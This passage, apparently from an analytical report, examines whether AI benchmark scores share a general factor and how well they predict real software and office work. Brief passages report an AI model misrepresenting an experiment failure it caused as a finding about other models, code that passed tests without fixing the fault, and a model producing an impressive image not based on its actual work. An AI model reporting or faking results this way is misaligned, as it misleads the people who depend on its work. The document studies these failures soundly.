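where f is the model's level on the factor, λ is the test's loading (how closely the test follows the factor), and e is everything peculiar to that test, including luck. If two tests share nothing but the factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.96 for arithmetic and 0.84 for each of the others fit the table, because 0.96 × 0.84 is about 0.8 and 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, which is over 90% for arithmetic and about 70% for history and coding.

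A general factor is one that accounts for most of the shared variation across many tests. Factor analysis can reveal such a factor but not what it is. For example, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed all rise together, so factor analysis would show a strong general factor, which would mostly be age.

### The pattern in language models

In people, scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a stronger pattern in language models. They downloaded public results for 3,862 models in March 2024, removed near-copies to leave 591, and compared scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general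 factor accounted for 66% of the variation.

They had also expected to find four narrower abilities, borrowed from a theory of human intelligence: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. That model didn't fit the data. The model that fit had a general factor and one weaker factor that combined knowledge and reading.

Four of their tests show why one factor wasn't enough. The correlations among GSM8K's arithmetic problems, a set of harder mathematics questions and a US history test imply loadings of 0.83, 0.97 and 0.81 on a single factor. In the fourth test, HellaSwag, a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Its correlations with the two mathematics tests imply a loading of 0.6 to 0.7, but its correlation of 0.82 with US history would require a loading of 1.01, above the maximum of 1. HellaSwag and the history test must share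 something that the mathematics tests lack, probably reading.

The average correlation of 0.73 is partly due to the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 consisted of MMLU questions, so they shared a format, and three sets of general-knowledge questions were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. Long tests also produce higher correlations because luck affects them less. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still higher than in people. Ilić and Gignac avoided calling the factor intelligence. None of their tests involved spatial reasoning, and a model might score well simply because it had learned more.

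### Separating ability from size

Language models differ greatly in size, which researchers measure by counting parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models usually do better at almost everything, so size could play the role that age plays in the school. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) tested how much of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from model size. He took the scores of 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language tasks, and found an average correlation of 0.64 between the parts. He then predicted each score from the model's size and correlated what was left over. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the pattern,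 but a model that beat the prediction for its size on one task still tended to beat it on others.

Kearns also argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflected model size. In a standard analysis of his data, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In his own analysis, which lets size influence each ability, the largest accounted for 41% and the next for 36%. But he also stretched the scale so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. When he stretched the scale and left size out, the largest factor still accounted for 41%. The fall from 72% therefore came from the stretching and is weak evidence for his claim about size.

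His model also predicted scores on tasks it hadn't been fitted to somewhat better than a rival method did. It was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was well within what chance could produce.

### Twelve tests from one leaderboard

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether work-sample benchmarks measure anything that other benchmarks miss. Its data cover 421 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The study uses release dates instead of parameter counts, which developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish.

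Four of the 12 tests imitate paid work. They are GDPval's office tasks, Terminal-Bench's computer tasks, and two tests where a model serves a simulated customer, one of which is set at a bank. The other eight include GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, and tests of coding, physics and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 tests, and the main results come from those.

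Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.79. Each of the 12 tests contributes one unit of variation. The strongest dimension accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units, and the next for only 0.91. In random data of the same size, the second dimension can reach 1.57 by chance, so under the rule Zhu had chosen beforehand, only the first was worth keeping.

Zhu had also set a threshold for each hypothesis before the analysis. Two of the results fell short. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for.)

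| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | over 50% of shared variation | 74.5% | supported |
| That factor tracks release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505 | supported |
| Removing the date trend shrinks it | a fall of at least 15 points | 14.9 points | failed |
| Work-sample tests form their own factor | a separate factor after removing the date trend | none | failed |
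| Several factors predict work-sample scores better than a simple average | a clear gain overall and on most of the four tests | a clear gain overall and on three | supported, but only with some methods |

The 74.5% figure is not firm, because it depends on how Zhu set up the analysis. A single factor would account for 100% of the shared variation by definition, so Zhu had to extract three factors to calculate the figure, although the rule supported only one. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the figure rose to 90.2%.

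The result missed the threshold by a tenth of a point, but the margin of error runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. With one configuration per model, the fall was 24.1 points, which would have passed. The sample is too small to show how much of the general factor is a date trend. Zhu also based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns, taking the drop from 72% to 41% reported there for the effect of correcting for size. Zhu admits the mistake but did not change the threshold.

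Newer models have better data and training methods, so removing the date trend removes some real improvement.

The four work-sample tests did not form a factor of their own, which means that in these data their scores mostly rise and fall with scores on the other tests. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four did group together, but the group also included a test of factual recall and another coding test, so "ability to work" would be a poor name for that factor.

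The same exploratory analysis bears on whether GPQA Diamond measures reasoning. With the date trend removed, GPQA Diamond had a loading of 0.95 on a factor it shared with tests of following instructions and reading long documents, but only 0.04 on the factor that dominated CritPt, a test of research-level physics problems. This evidence is weak because the three factors are themselves doubtful, but it doesn't support calling GPQA Diamond a reasoning test.

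Kearns points out that high correlations among all benchmarks cast doubt on labels that name a specific ability, because a mathematics test should correlate more closely with other mathematics tests than with a geography quiz. The same correlations support the claim that one general ability lies behind the scores.

### Predicting one test from the others

For the last hypothesis, Zhu hid each work-sample test in turn and predicted its scores from other information about the same models.

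| Information used | Variation explained, average of four work-sample tests |
|---|---|
| Release date and size | 46% |
| Simple average of the other 11 tests | 77% |
| Three factors from the other 11 tests | 81% |

A simple average of the scores provides most of the predictive accuracy, and the three factors add a little. The factors improved predictions with the two linear methods Zhu tried but worsened them with two methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate to begin with. The factors also improved predictions for most of the other eight tests, so the gain wasn't specific to work-sample tests. Zhu concludes that a leaderboard should report its tests separately because the average loses some useful information.

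Zhu predicted each work-sample test's scores from 11 other tests, which always included the other three work-sample tests. GDPval's scores, for example, were predicted partly from Terminal-Bench's. The 77% therefore doesn't prove that exam scores alone predict performance at work. Zhu didn't hide all four work-sample tests at once, which would have tested that better.

All 12 sets of scores also come from one leaderboard on one day. Artificial Analysis ran every test itself, which makes the scores easier to compare, but a fault in its setup could have lowered a model's scores on several tests and raised the correlations. GDPval, however realistic, is still a test, so its correlation with another test can't show that a model will succeed at a job.

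The results do support a modest prediction, that a newer model with a much higher average than an older one will probably do better on a test neither has taken. There are exceptions. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on most tests but lower on GDPval when Artificial Analysis ran it. Llama 4 Maverick's GDPval score was among those that fell furthest below Zhu's predictions.

The average is less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month. Its predictions missed by about 0.47 standard deviations on a typical work-sample score. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a model predicted to score two standard deviations above another, as a new model might be when compared with an old one, will outscore it more than 99 times in 100. If the predicted gap is 0.3 standard deviations, it will do so only about two times in three. Rival models launched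 together usually have similar averages, so a buyer learns more from the individual tests closest to the intended use.

### Putting every benchmark on one scale

Averages are also limited because models from different years have rarely taken the same tests. An old model would score zero on today's hardest mathematics problems, and nobody bothers to run a new one on a test its predecessors mastered. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking tests through the models they have in common. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took a harder one, B's results make it possible to compare A with C.

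The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. The predicted score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. There were 1,324 of these, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the scores that a complete table would have.

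The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test about what ambiguous sentences refer to, and WinoGrande's α is set to 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%, a difference of 10 points. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2.65 and an α of 3, it predicts 4% and 50%, so the same difference in capability produces a difference of 46 points.

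One number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. It accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 known scores. Models from the same company tend to differ from the predictions in similar ways. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A separate analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that a second dimension explained much of the variation that the first did not. He called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

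Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with results from METR, which measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. Their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that time, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is a good reason to prefer a combined scale to any single score, although METR's tasks are also tests.

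Epoch AI uses the same method, with newer data, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that one number can describe a model, so a good fit shows that the number is useful but doesn't prove that models have one underlying ability. The result also depends on which benchmarks are included. Mathematics and reasoning are probably overrepresented, and splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Google DeepMind, whose models are on the scale, paid for the research.

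### Why rankings carry over better than scores

GPT-5 gets half marks on the imaginary test above and an A on WinoGrande, but it ranks ahead of GPT-4 on both. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that models' percentages typically change from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, while the order of the models largely stays the same. He calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

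The original evidence comes from a second ImageNet test set, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took new photographs from Flickr, the website that had supplied the old ones, choosing pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions, then tested existing programs on 10,000 of the new pictures.

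| Program | Old test | New test | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The drop was as large as about five years of progress in the field, yet it was so regular that a simple formula described it:

new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

For ResNet-152 the formula gives 66.7%, 0.3 points from the real result. Recht and colleagues think scores dropped because the new pictures were a little harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the programs scored almost as well as they had on the old ones. If the drop came from researchers spending years tuning their programs to the old photographs, the newest programs, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most, but they generally lost slightly less.

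The top of the table was less stable. PNASNet and NASNet, which had been 0.4 points apart, changed places. A ranking can carry over well overall, from first to sixty-fifth, without reliably showing which model is first.

Rankings also stayed the same after a much bigger change of data. *ImageNot* (2024) describes a dataset of noisy web pictures that its creators made as different from ImageNet as they could, except in size. According to Hardt, the main programs of the ImageNet era kept the same order when trained from scratch on the new dataset.

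Whether a ranking is enough depends on the decision. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes a relative score, which shows whether one model is better than another, from an absolute score, which shows how well a model performs. A relative score is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a change improved a model. A hospital deciding whether a model is safe enough to use needs an absolute score, because even the best of ten models may make too many mistakes.

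Hardt doubts that language models' rankings are as stable as those of the ImageNet programs. Those programs all trained on the same pictures, but a language model can rank higher because its developer trained it more on questions like those in the test. He proposes giving every model the same training on such questions before testing it, as he and his co-authors did with MMLU and GSM8K.

Another problem with combining many tests into one ranking is that adding weak models can change which model comes first. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on three tests, and model A beats model B on two of them but loses to it on the third. A comes first. Now add two weak models that finish behind both on the first two tests but place between B and A on the third. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2.0, while B's are still 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.67. B takes the lead,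 although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top models in this way.

### Commonsense tests that predict unevenly

Model rankings can differ between tests meant to measure the same ability. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on four well-known common-sense benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They also gave the models eight smaller tasks that should also need common sense, such as identifying a character's false belief, recognising sarcasm, or understanding an indirect request.

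The benchmarks predicted scores well on two of the eight tasks. One tested false beliefs, and its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.88 with WinoGrande's. The other tested physical events, such as whether a sequence of actions is possible. Predictions for sarcasm and for recognising emotions in conversation were worse than guessing the average score for every model. On a task about what speakers imply without saying, some correlations were negative, so models with better scores on those benchmarks tended to do worse. Across all the comparisons, a model's rank changed by an average of six places out of 23.

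A benchmark's subject gave little indication of which tasks its scores would predict. Overall, the benchmarks predicted performance on tasks in their own area slightly less well than on tasks in other areas, although a test of social common sense, for example, should predict performance on social tasks better than on physical ones. None of the correlations was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests, but 23 models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

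Some of the unevenness is probably noise. The emotion task had only 31 questions, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 9 points, and random errors that large would hide even a strong relationship. But the false-belief task had about 192 questions and the implied-meaning task about 121, so test length can't easily explain why one correlation was strongly positive and others were negative. The models were open-weight and fairly small (1 billion to 72 billion parameters), and the leading commercial models might have behaved differently.

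Gevers and Daelemans also tried repaired versions of the four benchmarks, in which researchers had removed bad questions or reworded the text. Three of the four ranked the models much as the originals had, and none was reliably better at predicting the other tasks. The fourth, a reworded WinoGrande that Gevers and Daelemans had made earlier with two colleagues, predicted the false-belief task much less well than the original, with a correlation of 0.35 instead of 0.88. Although the repairs may well have made the tests fairer, they didn't make the scores more useful for choosing a model.

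## Benchmark results compared with software and office work

To find out whether anyone would use a model's work, researchers have to show it to the people who would normally accept or reject it. Comparing benchmarks with one another can't answer that question. Software is a good place to start because most projects already have such people, called maintainers, who decide which proposed changes go into the program.

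### Passing the tests and passing review

In March 2026, the research organisation METR compared maintainers' decisions with scores on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and 47 written by people, without being told which were which. The models were GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

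The maintainers approved only about 68% of the 47 human-written fixes, although the projects had adopted all of them. METR took this as a sign of how strict or inconsistent the reviewing was, and divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to adjust for it. A model with 34% approval therefore has an adjusted rate of 50%, and a model approved as often as the human programmers would have 100%.

The adjusted approval rates averaged 24.2 points below the models' test scores, and the unadjusted rates averaged 34.9 points below. Together these figures imply that the average model passed the automated tests on about 58% of tasks but won approval on only 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. These averages imply a rejection rate of a little over 40% with the adjustment and 60% without it.

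The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% interval is about 54% to 80%, and the published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would shrink to about 15 points if the true figure were 54% and grow to about 29 if it were 80%. The gap also ranged from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. There was clearly a gap, but its size could be quite different with other reviewers.

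Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other parts of the program. Others passed the tests but didn't fix the reported fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes from it that passed without fixing the fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

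Maintainers reviewed few of the changes that had failed the tests, and the main analysis counts every failed change as a rejection. This would understate the models' performance if the tests often rejected good work. A check of 31 failed changes, covering 27 tasks, found only one task where the tests had done so. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more overly strict tests, but it looked at tasks that a model kept failing. Neither sample was random.

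The models had one attempt at each task and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human programmers usually revise a change after review. METR acknowledges this and doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. However, they ignored the usual requirement that a change include its own tests, which made the review more lenient in that respect.

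The models in the study are also old by now. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that much of the enthusiasm for AI coding came with later models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the study didn't include. It also reports that Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, thinks capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes fast.

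The study includes a gap of roughly that kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when automated tests judged the work, but the figure fell to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged it. Both figures are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length. Going from 8 to 50 minutes takes 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months at Becker's pace. By then the test-based figure would have risen too, so a buyer would still have to adjust it downward. There is weak evidence that maintainer approval was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this disappears when the analysis includes only models that held the record at their release.

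### Does AI save experienced programmers time?

A maintainer's decision to accept or reject a change doesn't show whether AI saved time, because a rejected change may be easy to repair and an accepted one may have taken longer to check than to write. Measuring the time saved requires timing people at work. In a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, most of them an hour or two long. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%).

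The result surprised many people because the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. In a later post about communicating its research, METR (2025) worried that readers would take the result to mean that AI tools were generally useless. The organisation had recently found that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. Both findings can be true, because a programmer who has worked on a project for years can fix many faults faster than they can explain them to a model, while a newcomer to the project might save a lot of time.

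A follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. More seriously, METR considers the results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction.

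Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The average saving would be 26%, but if the programmer leaves those four tasks out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 10%.

METR therefore thinks that the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one, and that AI was probably helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Nobody knows how much more. A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), arrives at about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to give a high figure.

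Time has also become harder to record, because programmers who run AI agents often start one on a task and do something else while they wait. Some also said that their finished work differed in quality with and without AI, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote, and the timings don't measure that. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop programmers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would no longer be their own work.

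Neither the trials nor the maintainers' review included any leading model released since spring 2026. The study of the Fable 5 outage did, and it found that changes programmers made when they had the stronger model were no more likely to enter the finished software. Most other measurements of recent models at work come from outside programming.

### Two ways of testing office and freelance work

OpenAI built GDPval to cover as many kinds of office work as possible. From the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output, it picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts in each occupation wrote 30 tasks based on their own work, for a total of 1,320. These experts had an average of 14 years' experience, according to the paper that introduced GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The tasks include preparing a price quote for a buyer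 of medical equipment and answering a question about a government savings plan.

OpenAI scores a model by asking professionals to compare its work with that of a human expert in their field, without telling them which is which. They choose the better one or call it a tie. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported the first results, in which the leader, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied on 47.6% of 220 tasks. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro held the record at 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties (Brand and Burnham, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, 2026).

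That is a comparison with people. The GDPval results for GPT-6 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' adaptation, in which a language model compares one AI model's work with another's. These results can show that one model is better than another, but not how often either matches a professional.

The human graders may have rewarded attractive formatting. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 45% on spreadsheets, compared with 36% for GPT-5, although GPT-5 was more accurate and better at calculations. Clients care about formatting too, so some of the credit for it may have been deserved.

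The Remote Labor Index uses whole projects that clients had already paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI collected 240 of them from freelancers on the website Upwork, including 3D models, animated advertisements, floor plans and web applications. According to Scale AI, the median completion time was about 11.5 hours and the median price was $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

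The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Lowdown Blog (2026) describes the failures as mostly mundane. The work was poor in nearly half of the projects, incomplete in more than a third, and had basic technical faults such as corrupt files in almost a fifth. Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers, told The Washington Post (2026) that models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs".

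Scores then rose quickly. In July 2026, the project pass rate was 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable's rate corresponds to 38 of 240 projects, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 21%.

Early reports gave Fable a success rate of 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported that American export controls had interrupted Fable's evaluation after 218 projects. Counting the 22 missing projects as failures would have reduced the rate to 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models.

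### Why one score is 74% and the other 16%

The gap is very large, even allowing for the two figures coming from different models. Some obvious explanations don't account for it well. Brand and Burnham compared the two benchmarks with a third, APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
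| Origin of tasks | written by experts | real freelance projects | written by experts, then made harder for models |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | only what the task needs | only what the task needs | much more than the task needs |
| Judge | human experts | human evaluators | language model with a checklist |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

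Task length can't explain much of the difference between these benchmarks' scores. The Remote Labor Index has low scores, and its projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks in the table and its best score was also lower than GDPval's. The Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by the time they took a person and found that models did about as well on long ones as on short ones. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. Length may still matter within one kind of work, such as programming.

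Both benchmarks include all the context the model needs, so supplied context doesn't explain the difference between them either. It does help explain why both are easier than a job, where an office worker often has to find out which files matter and what the boss meant before starting.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have similar standards of acceptance in that both compare the model's work with a professional's. But a GDPval grader only has to prefer one document to another, while a Remote Labor Index evaluator has to judge the work as a client paying for a finished project would. That evaluator should reject an attractive animation that ignores half the brief. Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI gives little information about its instructions to GDPval graders. If some graders chose the document that looked better, GDPval's standard would be easier to meet.

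The kind of work is probably the main reason that results differ between the Remote Labor Index and GDPval. The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that an evaluator can judge by looking or listening, so many involve video, 3D modelling or design, while most GDPval tasks involve research and writing. Models are generally weaker with images than with text. In the Remote Labor Index tests, they also had to use free alternatives to Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360, which don't run on the system used.

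Newer results also show how much a score depends on the choice of tasks. The best model on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page now scores 75.5% on APEX-Agents, up from 30% in February, although Mercor revised the benchmark in between. In November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of work in fields such as chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12%. Scores of 75%, 16% and 12% each describe performance on one collection of tasks, whose makers decided how hard to make them, and not the share of human work that AI can do.

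### The newest models at one employer

Epoch AI took a more direct approach and gave six AI models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, including designing graphics, drafting short research articles and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, with its own workspace and Google account, but only one attempt and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

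*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the items on the checklists that Epoch had written for its staff's work. But if an employee had submitted any of the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for changes.

In one task, Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. The report would have misled readers unless they noticed the mistake, in which case they would have had to run the experiment again. The rest of the report could meet many checklist items and still be useless.

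The test covered only 11 tasks at one research organisation, whose staff wrote the standards. It also excludes some of the models' successes by design. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers keep dropping tasks that models master, the average could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over a growing share of the work.

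Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees, even though the two in the title lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

A model can improve steadily for a long time before an employer notices much benefit. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once. But an employer who needs finished work still sees a sudden jump in usefulness when the output becomes good enough to use without corrections.

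### Where the gap comes from

**Unstated requirements.** Maintainers rejected working code because it didn't follow their project's conventions, which bug reports don't mention. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics, but the model still produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer drew a simple one. A benchmark can only score work against written requirements, and much of what employers want has never been written down. This cause has the best support because there is evidence for it in both programming and office work.

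Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents all separate the task from the company's policies, strategy and earlier decisions. The model also receives one set of instructions and returns one set of files, while a freelancer would ask the client questions. The evidence on missing context is weaker, since nobody has run the same tasks with and without the context of a real company. Irrelevant files alone don't seem to be a great obstacle, because APEX-Agents contains many of them and models now do well on it.

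Tests don't check every aspect of quality. Some of the code in the maintainers' review passed every test without fixing the fault. In a more blatant example from the Remote Labor Index, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce a picture that would have impressed anyone who saw it alone but wasn't based on the model.

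The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened AI systems' files in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept them. The Center adjusted the judge until its average on four earlier systems matched the human evaluators', but it still missed flaws in the work and was far too generous to newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
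| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but a client who relied on it would accept two or three times as many projects as they should.

When a model's work is 65% right, someone has to find the mistakes, because the model doesn't mark them. Anthropic's study of its own staff, described in *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), gives some indication of how much human attention this takes. In an interactive session, the company's AI agent is idle 80% of the time, waiting for a person to reply. Not all of that delay is review, since the person may be in a meeting or directing another agent. Still, doubling the model's speed would shorten such a session only slightly.

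### When a model can do more than its score suggests

Benchmark scores can also understate what a model can do. The Remote Labor Index's first tests gave each model one hour for projects that take people days, on a computer with little of the relevant software installed. A freelancer would have failed under those conditions too. The testers have since raised the limit to 24 hours, installed more than 30 professional programs, and supplied a powerful graphics chip for projects that need one.

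The Center for AI Safety also added a second AI agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. Models tend to overrate their own output, and the Center found that this criticism improved the results. It hasn't published scores with and without the critic, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The improvements in time and software alone can't explain the rise to 15.8%, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had them and scored only about 4%. Fable 5 was probably much better at the work. It also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run.

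If an AI critic helps, comments from a person who knows the job should help more. Models couldn't get such comments in the maintainers' review or Epoch's test, so both may understate what a model can do for an employer who answers questions and asks for a second draft. Brand and Burnham also suspect that early APEX-Agents tests held models back by making them choose among 79 special tools, many of which repackaged common programming tools that the models could probably use better directly. A better harness can greatly raise a model's score, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

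A model that fails a test of complete automation can still be useful. An architect who would reject Fable's bathroom design might still use its floor plan and save an afternoon of work. That project would count as a failure in an automation rate, which doesn't include the time saved.

### A trial with 50 past tasks

A company can learn more about its own work from a small trial than from any of these benchmarks. An Epoch AI researcher who tried to automate his own job recommends picking real tasks that people do regularly, giving them to AI, and repeating the test as models improve.

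Suppose an insurance firm wants to know whether a model could draft its claim summaries, which take an employee about an hour each. The firm picks 50 finished claims at random from last year's records, because staff asked to suggest tasks will tend to pick either ones they find tedious or ones they think AI can do. The model gets the whole claim file as it was when the employee started. If someone removes the irrelevant letters first, the trial won't test whether the model can pick out the relevant ones, which is one of the harder parts of the job.

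Two experienced employees then grade the model's summaries, mixed with the 50 original human ones, without knowing who wrote each. All the summaries are in the same format, and neither grader sees two summaries of the same claim. Suppose the graders accept 30 of the model's summaries as they stand (60%) and 42 of the human ones (84%). Dividing the model's rate by the human rate, as in the maintainers' study, gives 71%, which is higher than the model's 60% because it compares the model with real employees rather than a perfect one.

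With 50 tasks, the 95% interval around the model's 60% runs from 46% to 72%, and the firm would need about 200 tasks to halve its width. The trial is large enough to distinguish a good model from a very poor one, but too small to choose between two good ones. For example, a second model with 24 accepted summaries would be 12 points behind. If the two models' results differed on 12 claims, the first model would be ahead on nine and the second on three. Two equally good models whose results differed on 12 claims would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

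The firm should also time its employees. During this timing, they need to check the model's summaries against the claim file alone, because in daily use there will be no human version to compare. Suppose instructing the model takes 5 minutes and checking the result takes 15. Of the 20 summaries the graders rejected, 12 each take another 25 minutes to correct, and 8 are so bad that an employee has to start again.

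| Outcome | Summaries | Employee's time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as it stands | 30 | 20 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Corrected | 12 | 45 minutes | 540 minutes |
| Redone by an employee | 8 | 80 minutes | 640 minutes |
| All | 50 | 36 minutes on average | 1,780 minutes |

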